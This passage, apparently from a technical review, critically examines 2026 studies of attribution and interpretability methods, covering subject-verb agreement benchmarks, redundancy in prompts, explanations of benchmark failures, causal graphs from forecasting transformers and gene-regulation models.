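One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank. If a token of the subject has the highest score, the method gets 1 for that sentence. If the best-placed token of the subject ranks second, the method gets 1/2, and if it ranks third, 1/3. The results are averages over the sentences:

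| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP, attention held fixed | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
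| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to the logit through the attention blocks, is best on GPT-2. AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the attention weights, is best on Llama but only third on GPT-2. On the smaller BERT, the plain gradient is slightly ahead of AttnLRP, though both place the subject among the two highest-scoring tokens 77.5% of the time. Gradient times input is close to random on GPT-2, as is the plain gradient on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking depends so much on the model family, given how similar the families' components are.

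A further measure is the share of positive relevance, meaning relevance in favour of the right verb, that falls on the subject. This share never exceeded 0.41 for any method and model, so most of the positive relevance went to other words. Another measure counts a token as correct if it is inside the subject and has a positive score, or outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. On this measure, every method except gradient times input did worse than random scores. The researchers conclude that the measure was unsuitable because other words can also legitimately support the right verb.

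An attribution method's score can depend as much on the benchmark's answer key as on the method. An earlier benchmark from the ALTI-Logit team treated the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to another clause. On the small GPT-2, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 with that key and 0.81 with the corrected one. This difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on the same model.

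### When the answer key may be wrong about the model

A correct parse only shows which word the verb should agree with. Arras and colleagues assume that the model relied on that word. This assumption is more reasonable for their data than for arbitrary text, because the nouns between that word and the verb all have the wrong number. A model that made the verb agree with one of them would choose the wrong verb form and be excluded from the evaluation.

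Correct predictions must therefore depend mostly on something that carries the subject's number, but this needn't be the subject itself. "These" or "several" before the noun also carries it, and so can an earlier verb, as in the farmers example. BERT can also use words after the gap. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ in their usual place", "their" shows that the subject is plural. If BERT relied on "their", a faithful method would rank that word first and score lower as a result.

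An unfaithful method could perform well just as easily. Half of the inputs to GPT-2 have at most eight tokens, and the subject is often the first noun in such short inputs. A procedure that gave the first noun the top score without running the model would probably do well.

The changes in ranking are ambiguous for the same reason. AttnLRP finds the subject more reliably in Llama than in GPT-2. The method may work worse on GPT-2, or GPT-2 may rely more on other words, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. Hao makes the opposite assumption, that LRP is reliable, and uses it to judge the model.

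Swapping nouns would avoid this circularity. For each model, one could keep only the sentences in which changing the subject's number reverses the model's verb preference and changing the other cues has little effect. The subject would then be the correct attribution because the model's choice depends on it, rather than because grammar requires it. This takes a few extra runs per sentence, and some edits to real text would also require changing words such as "these".

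### Repeated instructions in long prompts

Prompts for current language models often repeat information. A system might include the same instruction in every message, or a search tool might return overlapping passages. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) argues that common attribution methods spread credit over the copies, making it look as though the model had several independent reasons for its answer.

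Their alternative, called RISE, scores whole units of a prompt, such as an instruction, a passage or a question. If $C_i$ is one unit, $C_{-i}$ is the rest of the prompt and $T$ is the model's distribution over the next token, the score is

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i; T \mid C_{-i})}{\sum_j I(C_j; T \mid C_{-j})}$$

The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing a unit reduces our uncertainty about the output when we already know all the other units, averaged over many prompts. If half of the prompts ask for an answer in English and half in French, and this instruction alone determines the language, the instruction carries one bit of information.

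If the instruction appears twice in every prompt, each copy can be inferred from the other, so each carries zero bits given the rest and RISE scores both zero. A user might conclude that the instruction can be removed, but deleting both copies would change the language of the answer. Occlusion has the same problem when either of two inputs is enough on its own.

Sengupta and colleagues state this result for exact duplicates. They also claim that adding a redundant unit leaves every original unit's score unchanged, which contradicts the first statement, because the original instruction loses its whole score when a copy is added. The second claim is wrong because RISE scores each unit against the rest of the prompt, which now includes the new unit.

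The researchers duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of prompts built from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models were small and old, mainly GPT-2, with OPT-125M for comparison. The researchers compared scores only when the model's answer stayed the same. They measured how stable the ranking of the units was, how many of the top five units stayed the same, and how much the scores were split across duplicates.

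| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five | Splitting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Removing one unit at a time | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE ranks last on stability and overlap, and attention weights score better than RISE on splitting, the measure it should be best at. Sengupta and colleagues say they expect lower stability from a method that moves credit away from copies. They also report much better figures for RISE by type of change, with splitting between 0.06 and 0.10 and a rank correlation between 0.69 and 0.74, but these are inconsistent with the values in the table.

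A separate test with GPT-2 and overlapping passages compared how removing the two highest-ranked units and removing the two lowest-ranked units affected the probability of the answer. RISE clearly beat attention weights. But simple removal had the same means and standard deviations as RISE, down to the last digit, so this test provides no evidence that RISE improves on removal.

The researchers criticise removal because it can give almost all the credit to the question, which in their example scores 0.92 under removal and about zero under RISE. They argue that deleting the question disrupts the answer whatever the passages contain. However, the answer does depend on the question, since a different question about the same passages would usually have a different answer. A score near zero is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to know what the output depends on.

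It is also questionable to require that scores stay the same whenever the answer does. Deleting an instruction changes the answer when the prompt contains only one copy, but not when it contains two. Both prompts produce the same answer, but only the first depends on that one unit to produce it, so a faithful removal score should change. A practical solution is to remove the copies together and score them as a group. Sengupta and colleagues define a group version of RISE that would restore the one-bit score to the two copies of the language instruction as a pair, although the user still has to know which units carry the same information.

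### Explaining failures on benchmarks

Contrastive explanation can also be applied to a model's mistakes in ordinary use. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026) tried this on four benchmarks, using AttnLRP and Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. They looked for the token at which an answer first went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They then used AttnLRP to explain the wrong token's logit minus the alternative's.

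In one example, a user asks for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smaller model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and adds a comma. Tan and his co-workers scored each word of the prompt by how much it favoured the comma over "and", so "commas" in the instruction should have a negative score. It did in the larger model but not in the smaller one. They call this failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

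Grammar supplies the alternative to "are", but in open-ended text somebody has to find one. Four language models proposed the first wrong token and people checked the proposals. The alternative had to lead to a correct answer when put in its place, and the wrong token's logit had to be more than 1 higher. Most failures didn't qualify:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share usable for attribution |
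|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

The main obstacle was the lack of a suitable alternative token, which ruled out between 37% and 68% of the failures on each benchmark. In programming, Tan and colleagues often couldn't identify the wrong token either. They could therefore use only mistakes that changing one token can fix. Errors that build up over many steps of reasoning have no such token, and the researchers leave those failures to future work.

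Attribution doesn't always give a useful explanation, even for a usable case. In a closer analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, the input token scores didn't help explain 23 (40%). For these, the researchers built attribution graphs, which show how relevance passes between positions from layer to layer. The graphs explained some of them, but many of the mathematics cases remained unexplained.

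For example, a model correctly wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 but then continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. The input tokens contain everything needed for the calculation, so scoring each of them can't show which step went wrong. Input scores worked better on GAIA2, even though its inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens. On GAIA2, IFEval and EvalPlus, the input scores alone were enough in most of the usable cases.

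Two annotators judged whether the scores or graphs explained each failure. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases. Calling a token underweighted also requires a judgment about what the model should have used, so these explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

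A masking test provides more direct evidence. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with LRP that holds attention fixed and 3.7 with gradients. The high-scoring tokens therefore affected the mistakes, but the test didn't require the model to choose the right token instead. They also didn't try masking tokens in random order, so we can't tell how many masks that would have taken.

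The explanations are fairly stable, but they also depend partly on which alternative the wrong token is compared with. When the researchers tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the IFEval failures of the smallest one. The larger models mostly preferred the correct alternative, and their total relevance was more negative. They take this as a sign that larger models improve for the right reasons. But the total largely follows the logit difference, so it would fall whenever a model stopped preferring the wrong token, for whatever reason. The relevance of each part of the prompt is more informative. The instructions had no negative relevance in the smallest model but clearly negative relevance in the larger ones, as one would expect if the larger models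 had started to use them.

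## Reading a dependency graph off a forecasting model

People who train a forecasting model often care more about the system it forecasts than about the model. They may want to know which measurements drive a river's flow, or which genes regulate which. One shortcut is to compute attribution scores for the forecasts and treat the highest scores as links in a dependency graph. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether this works. One claims that a transformer trained only to forecast already contains the causal graph, and the other that standard attribution methods can't recover even the model's own dependencies.

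### From scores to edges

Suppose a model predicts today's river flow from the flow, rainfall and soil moisture of the previous two days. An attribution method scores these six inputs for thousands of forecasts. One then averages the absolute scores and divides by their total:

| Input | Yesterday | Two days ago |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Rainfall | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Soil moisture | 0.15 | 0.02 |

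All six averages are positive because a trained network's output almost always depends at least slightly on every input, so drawing a graph requires a cut-off. Keeping the top two inputs gives edges from yesterday's flow and yesterday's rainfall, and keeping the top three adds soil moisture. Another rule keeps every input with more than an equal share, here 1/6 (0.167), which again leaves out soil moisture. Repeating this for the forecasts of rainfall and soil moisture completes the graph, in which every edge has a delay.

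### Granger causality

The procedure resembles Granger causality, a prediction-based definition of causality that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. A series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$ if past values of $X$ and $Y$ together predict $Y$ better than past values of $Y$ alone.

Pairwise Granger causality doesn't separate direct from indirect influence. If rain fills a reservoir on Monday and the reservoir feeds the river on Tuesday, rainfall Granger-causes river flow. In the multivariate version, the prediction also uses the past values of every other measured series. Once the reservoir's level is known, Monday's rain doesn't improve the prediction, so the link from rain to river disappears. Reading a graph off a forecasting model that receives all the series is closer to the multivariate version, but it uses attribution scores instead of testing whether predictions improve.

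Neither version guarantees causality in the ordinary sense. A falling barometer helps predict a storm, so it Granger-causes the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Air pressure affects both, and if nobody records it, no amount of data on barometers and storms will show that the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

### A theorem about gradients

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, state conditions under which mistakes like this can't occur. For each past measurement $x_j$ and each target $y$, they define

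$$H_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \log p(y \mid \text{all past measurements})\right)^2\right]$$

where $p$ is the true probability distribution of the target given the past. $H_j$ measures how strongly this distribution responds to small changes in $x_j$ when the other past measurements stay fixed. The theorem states that $H_j$ is positive if $x_j$ is a direct cause of $y$ and zero otherwise.

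The proof first shows that $H_j = 0$ means that $x_j$ and $y$ are conditionally independent given the other past measurements. Four main assumptions then connect conditional independence to causes. If $x_j$ isn't a direct cause of $y$, the assumptions imply that the two are conditionally independent, so $H_j = 0$. If it is a direct cause, they rule out conditional independence, so $H_j > 0$.

| Assumption | A case that violates it |
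|---|---|
| Hidden influences don't connect the target to measurements that aren't its causes | Air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, and nobody records it |
| Every cause acts with a delay of at least one time step | Rain raises the river within hours, but the data are daily |
| The model's window reaches back to every direct cause | Snow melts into the river months after it falls, and the window covers a week |
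| No dependence disappears through an exact cancellation | Whenever it rains, a dam operator holds back exactly as much water as the rain adds |

Suppose air pressure $u$ is independent from day to day with variance 1. A barometer shows $u$ plus noise of variance 1, and the next day's storm strength is $u$ plus other noise. The best prediction of storm strength from the barometer is then 0.5 times its reading. The gradient is therefore 0.5, and the method draws an edge from barometer to storm even though the barometer does not affect the storm.

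For the second, suppose today's rain is 0.8 times yesterday's plus noise, and today's river flow is today's rain plus noise. The model doesn't have today's rain as an input, so its best forecast of today's flow is 0.8 times yesterday's rain. The graph then has an edge from yesterday's rain to today's flow, although yesterday's rain affects today's flow only through today's rain. An effect that acts within one time step therefore looks like a delayed one.

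The theorem would apply to any model that had learned the true distribution, not only to transformers. Most of its causal content comes from the assumptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that White and Lu had already connected Granger causality to structural causes in 2010, under a similar condition on hidden variables, and add the assumption about cancellations, which makes the match exact, and a criterion computable from gradients.

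### From the true distribution to a trained network

In practice, the transformer doesn't estimate the whole distribution. It minimises the squared error of its forecasts, so it learns the average outcome, $f(x)$. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance $\sigma^2$, this is enough, because then

$$H_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

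A forecast trained with squared error can't reveal a cause that changes only how variable the outcome is. Let $y = e^{x} n$, where $n$ is standard normal noise. The average of $y$ is zero for every value of $x$, so the gradient of the forecast is zero and the graph misses the edge, although $H = 2$. More data wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues chose squared error for simplicity and suggest other training objectives for such cases.

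A finite network can also have inaccurate gradients even when its forecasts are accurate. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000 x_j)$ to a perfect forecast changes it by at most 0.01, but raises the average squared gradient for the irrelevant input $x_j$ from 0 to 50. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this function, but the chain from the first section gives a realistic example. A network that gives equal weight to $x_1$ and its near-copy $x_2$ forecasts almost as well as the best possible network, yet its gradient is as large for the indirect cause as for the direct one.

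The third gap is between gradients and the scores that Wang and colleagues actually use. They apply AttnLRP, average the absolute relevance of each input over the data, and treat the result as a quantity that rises and falls with the average squared gradient. They don't prove this, and it isn't true in general even for plain gradient times input. Take

$$f = x_1 + 0.45\,x_2^2$$

with independent standard normal inputs. The average squared gradients are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.81 for $x_2$, but the average absolute values of gradient times input are 0.80 and 0.90, so the ranking flips. This would be harmless if non-causes scored exactly zero, since any positive score would then mark an edge. With a trained network, the edges depend on the ranking.

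AttnLRP also changes the gradient inside attention, and can give little relevance there to a token that determines which tokens the network attends to, like the selector in the earlier example. In a time series, that token could be the measurement that switches the system from one regime to another.

Wang and colleagues checked the relevance scores against the network by shifting each input by one standard deviation and measuring the average change in the forecast. The changes correlated strongly with the scores, especially on linear data. This is evidence that the scores are faithful to the network, but not evidence about causes, because shifting the network's input doesn't change the river itself.

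### How well the transformer recovered simulated graphs

To test the graphs, the researchers simulated systems with known causes. The standard version has 10 variables, delays of up to 5 steps and an average of 3 direct causes per variable. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the reported edges that are real) and recall (the share of the real edges that the method reports):

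$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The baselines include PCMCI, which runs a series of conditional-independence tests; VAR-LiNGAM, which fits linear equations and relies on non-Gaussian noise; DYNOTEARS, which fits linear equations with a penalty on edges; and TCDF, which uses convolutional networks.

| Simulated data | Transformer | Best baseline |
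|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.98 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.97 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
| Smooth functions that only rise or only fall | 0.40 | 0.36 (PCMCI) |
| Small neural networks plus noise | 0.64 | 0.59 (PCMCI) |
| Small neural networks with noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 (PCMCI) |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.18 (TCDF) |
| Linear, graph changes once, a million steps | 0.79 | 0.56 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
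| Linear, ten successive graphs, a million steps | 0.25 | 0.19 (VAR-LiNGAM) |

The transformer has a large advantage on systems that are both nonlinear and big, and on systems whose graph changes once. On small stationary systems, at least one baseline usually does about as well. The scores of around 0.6 or lower on nonlinear data mean that many edges are wrong or missing, even though the simulations with 10 observed variables and no hidden ones satisfy the theorem's main assumptions.

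Some of the comparisons are doubtful. On nonlinear data with long delays, where the transformer scores at least 0.95, the results for PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and both Granger tests are identical to those on the linear data, including the standard deviations. DYNOTEARS is a linear method that scores about 0.1 on most other nonlinear data, so its 0.95 here suggests somebody copied the linear results or reused the linear data.

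The multivariate Granger test has an F1 score of only 0.32 on the standard linear data, with a precision of 0.20, but these scores probably understate its accuracy. When the longest delay is 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps, its precision is 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 or 0.02, which is one divided by the number of possible delays. This is probably because the test identifies pairs of series without specifying a delay, while the scoring counted every delay as a separate edge. If so, almost every pair it identified was correct, and with its recall of 0.78, its F1 score for pairs would be close to 0.88.

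Nor does the success seem peculiar to transformers. A simple convolutional network performed comparably in many settings. On three benchmarks based on real measurements, Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with a penalty on its gradients and compared it with a two-layer network without attention. They measured the chance that a true edge outranks a false one, which doesn't require a cut-off:

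| Benchmark | Transformer | Two-layer network | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Traffic | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Medical | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

### Who decided to keep three edges?

For the simulations, the researchers kept the three highest-scoring inputs for each variable, which matches the average number of direct causes they had set in the simulator. The baselines didn't get this information. PCMCI, for example, found all 27 true edges in the standard linear data but reported about 53 in total. Keeping only its three strongest edges per variable might have brought it much closer to the transformer, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

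The fixed number also explains the results with hidden variables. The F1 score falls steadily as more variables are hidden, and Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links because they have no mechanism for hidden variables. The number of edges in the following table can be worked out from the precision, recall and error counts that they report:

| Hidden variables | True edges | Edges kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
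|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 30 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 23 | 30 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13 | 30 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Hiding a variable removes its edges from the true graph, but the procedure kept 30 edges every time. With 13 true edges, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 0.44, which is what the transformer achieved. All the true edges were among the top three for their targets in all four cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether hidden variables misled the transformer, because a fixed number of edges forces false ones into the graph whatever their scores. DYNOTEARS, which determines how many edges to report, scored 0.93 with ten hidden variables.

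For systems with hidden variables, the researchers propose refining the transformer's graph with L-PCMCI, a method designed for such systems. For effects within one time step, they add every possible edge of that kind and refine the result with PCMCI+ or DYNOTEARS. They report clear improvements in both cases, though part of the gain with hidden variables could come simply from deleting the surplus edges.

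On real data, nobody knows the right number of edges to keep for each variable. Wang and colleagues varied the number from one to five and found that it mattered considerably on linear data, where the ranking was good, and less on nonlinear data. They suggest using knowledge of the field to choose the number, or keeping the strongest edges across the whole graph so that some variables can have more causes than others.

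### Three small models

The negative case asks for less, since it concerns the graph of the model and not the causes in the world. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, draws an edge from an input to a forecast if the two are statistically dependent once all the other inputs are known. It calls an explanation DAG-faithful if the graph obtained from its scores implies the same conditional independencies. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, has arrows but no loops.)

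The preprint derives two requirements from this. Models that agree on all data that can occur must get the same scores, and an input must get a score of zero if it is independent of the forecast given the other inputs. According to its abstract, existing methods confuse direct with indirect influence when successive measurements are correlated.

The test uses two successive measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three models. For the first two models, $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \text{noise}$. For the third, $x_2 = \delta x_1$ exactly. The published scores are consistent with $\delta = 0.5$ and a weight of 0.5 on the extra terms, and the weight on $x_2$ doesn't affect the argument, so take it to be 1:

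$$f_1 = x_2, \qquad f_2 = x_2 + 0.5x_1, \qquad f_3 = x_2 + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5x_1)$$

In $f_1$, $x_1$ matters only because it influences $x_2$, so its score should be zero. In $f_2$, $x_1$ has a direct effect, so its score should be positive. In $f_3$, the bracket is zero for all data that can occur, so the model gives the same forecasts as $f_1$ and, according to the preprint, the score should again be zero.

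| Method | Score of $x_1$ in $f_1$ | In $f_2$ | In $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint's expected result | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

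The results in the first two columns contradict the abstract for most of the familiar methods. Saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and TimeSHAP all separate $f_1$ from $f_2$ correctly despite the correlation. This is expected of a gradient, which changes $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed and so excludes the indirect route. Only ShapTime clearly attributes an indirect effect to $x_1$. A score of 0.01 counts as a failure for TS-MULE in $f_1$ but as a success for Dynamask in $f_2$, so a cut-off slightly above 0.01 would reverse both verdicts.

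*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* also presents a theorem that SHAP isn't DAG-faithful in general. According to its proof sketch, which uses a model like $f_1$, both common versions of SHAP give $x_1$ a nonzero score. As in the earlier SHAP example, this is true only of the version based on conditional expectations, which is enough for the theorem. The preprint's own Kernel SHAP score of 0.00 contradicts it for the version that treats inputs as independent.

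The formal proof concerns a different measure, the average absolute change in the expected forecast when one learns only $x_1$. This measure is positive for $f_1$ because knowing $x_1$ helps predict $x_2$, and one can choose the weight of $x_1$ in $f_2$ so that both models get exactly the same score. The proof is valid for this measure, but most methods in the table calculate something else.

FIT and WinIT replace a missing input with a value sampled from its distribution given the other inputs. The preprint describes these methods and Dynamask as the most promising because they don't produce false edges. But FIT and WinIT missed the true edge in $f_2$, and a method that always returned zero would have had the same results.

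### When one input is an exact copy

On the remaining model, $f_3$, every gradient and SHAP method in the table fails by the preprint's standard. The model can be rewritten as $1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$, so its gradient for $x_1$ is −0.25, and changing $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed would change the output. The scores therefore describe the model's functional dependence correctly. The preprint objects that such a change produces data that can't occur.

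However, the preprint applies its definition inconsistently, removing the edge from $x_1$ but keeping the one from $x_2$. If $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$, then $x_1$ determines both $x_2$ and the forecast. Neither can vary once $x_1$ is known, so $x_2$ is independent of the forecast given $x_1$, and its edge should be removed too. By the same argument, $x_1$ is independent of the forecast given $x_2$. Applied consistently, the definition would leave the graph with no edges, even though the forecast changes with every new pair of measurements.

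The data can't justify keeping only that edge either. On any data that can occur, $f_1 = x_2$ and $f_1 = 0.5x_1$ give the same output. Under the first requirement, these two formulas must get identical scores, so a method that meets it can't show which measurement the model uses.

The conclusion about $f_3$ also depends on the copy being exact. If $x_2$ contains any noise, the forecast still varies with $x_1$ once $x_2$ is known, so the preprint's definition includes an edge from $x_1$ and the gradient of −0.25 correctly indicates it. Exact copies do occur, for example when a dataset contains the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Wang and colleagues exclude them by requiring that the past measurements have a joint probability density, which is impossible if one measurement determines another.

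Near-copies remain a practical problem. With a little noise in $x_2$, the bracketed term in $f_3$ contributes almost nothing to the forecast, but it still adds an amount to $x_1$'s score that doesn't shrink as the noise does. Someone who draws edges only for the highest-scoring inputs could include one that hardly improves the prediction.

The definition has a separate problem when a model makes several forecasts, because it also holds the other forecasts fixed. Suppose one input $x$ produces two forecasts, $x$ and $2x$. Holding the second forecast fixed also fixes $x$ and the first forecast, so the edge from $x$ to the first forecast disappears, as does the edge to the second for the same reason. Removing the other forecasts from the definition would fix this.

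To fix this, the preprint proposes storing one score for every combination of source variable, target variable and delay. The averaged relevances of Wang and colleagues already have this form. A way to calculate the scores that satisfies both requirements is missing, and the preprint does not provide one.

### Genes with known regulation

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied gene regulation with both a known network and much stricter controls. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, they simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by 10 others, then trained a model to predict how all the genes respond when an intervention raises or lowers the activity of one. The model combines scGPT, a transformer for gene-expression data, with STATE, a module that predicts the response to such interventions.

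The simulator makes it possible to calculate direct and total effects. If the matrix $A$ contains the strengths of regulation and the vector $\gamma$ contains the intervention, the effects on the genes' average activity are

$$\text{direct} = A\gamma, \qquad \text{total} = -A^{-1}\gamma$$

The second formula follows from the system's equilibrium, where $Ax + b + \gamma = 0$ and $b$ is a constant. Suppose that in a chain of three genes, the first activates the second with strength 2, the second activates the third with strength 3, and each gene's activity decays at a rate of 1. Raising the input to the first gene by 1 has a direct effect of 2 on the second gene and none on the third, but the total effects are 2 on the second and 6 on the third. The third gene responds most even though the first does not act on it directly, so ranking edges by size of response would put an edge that does not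 exist first.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP to compute two scores. One is the relevance of the intervention itself for each predicted gene, and the other is the relevance of the target gene's activity in the untreated cell. They compared both with a much simpler measure that needs no attribution, the predicted change in each gene.

The relevance of the intervention identified direct links and their signs about as well as the predicted change did, and total effects slightly better. The relevance of the gene's own activity identified direct links only modestly better than chance and captured neither the signs nor the total effects. The measured changes in the simulated data did much better than any score from the model.

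Unfaithful scores probably don't explain this gap, because removing the intervention from the model's input changed the predictions in a pattern that correlated with the intervention's relevance at 0.81. But the model's typical error, averaged over all genes, was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for predicting the average treated cell every time. Even faithful scores can't reveal regulation that the model never learned.

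### What counts as better than chance

The researchers also ran the analysis on networks with random weights to test whether the apparent links came from training or from the architecture. After five passes through the training data, the LRP scores recovered more known links than the random networks' scores did, but the predicted changes did not yet do so. LRP scores might therefore show what a model is learning earlier in training than its predictions do.

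In practice, biologists know only some of the true links. To imitate this, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the six genes that changed most after each intervention and revealed only which of these were direct targets. All the scores recovered these targets better than two controls, one with randomly chosen targets and one with the scores shuffled between interventions.

A third control compared the scores with rewired networks, in which every gene keeps its number of regulators and targets but the links are random. With the limited set of known links as the reference, no score matched the true links significantly better than the rewired ones. The scores had picked out genes that respond strongly without distinguishing the direct targets among them. With the full network as the reference, the relevance of the gene's own activity had matched the true network better than any of the 999 rewired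 ones. Whether the same scores look like evidence of regulation therefore depends on which links are known and how chance is defined.

Wang and colleagues compare their graphs with random edges of about the right density, which is a much weaker control than a rewired network. A rewired network would be harder to beat if a few series influenced many others, because high scores for those series alone would recover many edges.

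Position in the sequence can distort such graphs too. Another model in the gene study, Cell2Sentence, takes a cell as a list of gene names sorted from most to least active. In a separate task, identifying cell types, relevance was highest for the first genes in the list and declined steadily. These genes may be informative because they are active, or the model may give more weight to early positions, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. scGPT avoids this problem because it receives each gene's activity as a number.

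Time series have a similar confound, since the latest measurement is often the most informative and always comes last. Wang and colleagues noticed that their transformer tended to assign more relevance to the most recent time steps even when the true causes were earlier. They attribute this largely to the way attention works. A graph from such a model may therefore contain too many short delays. Testing the method on simulated data with only long delays would show how many false short ones it adds.
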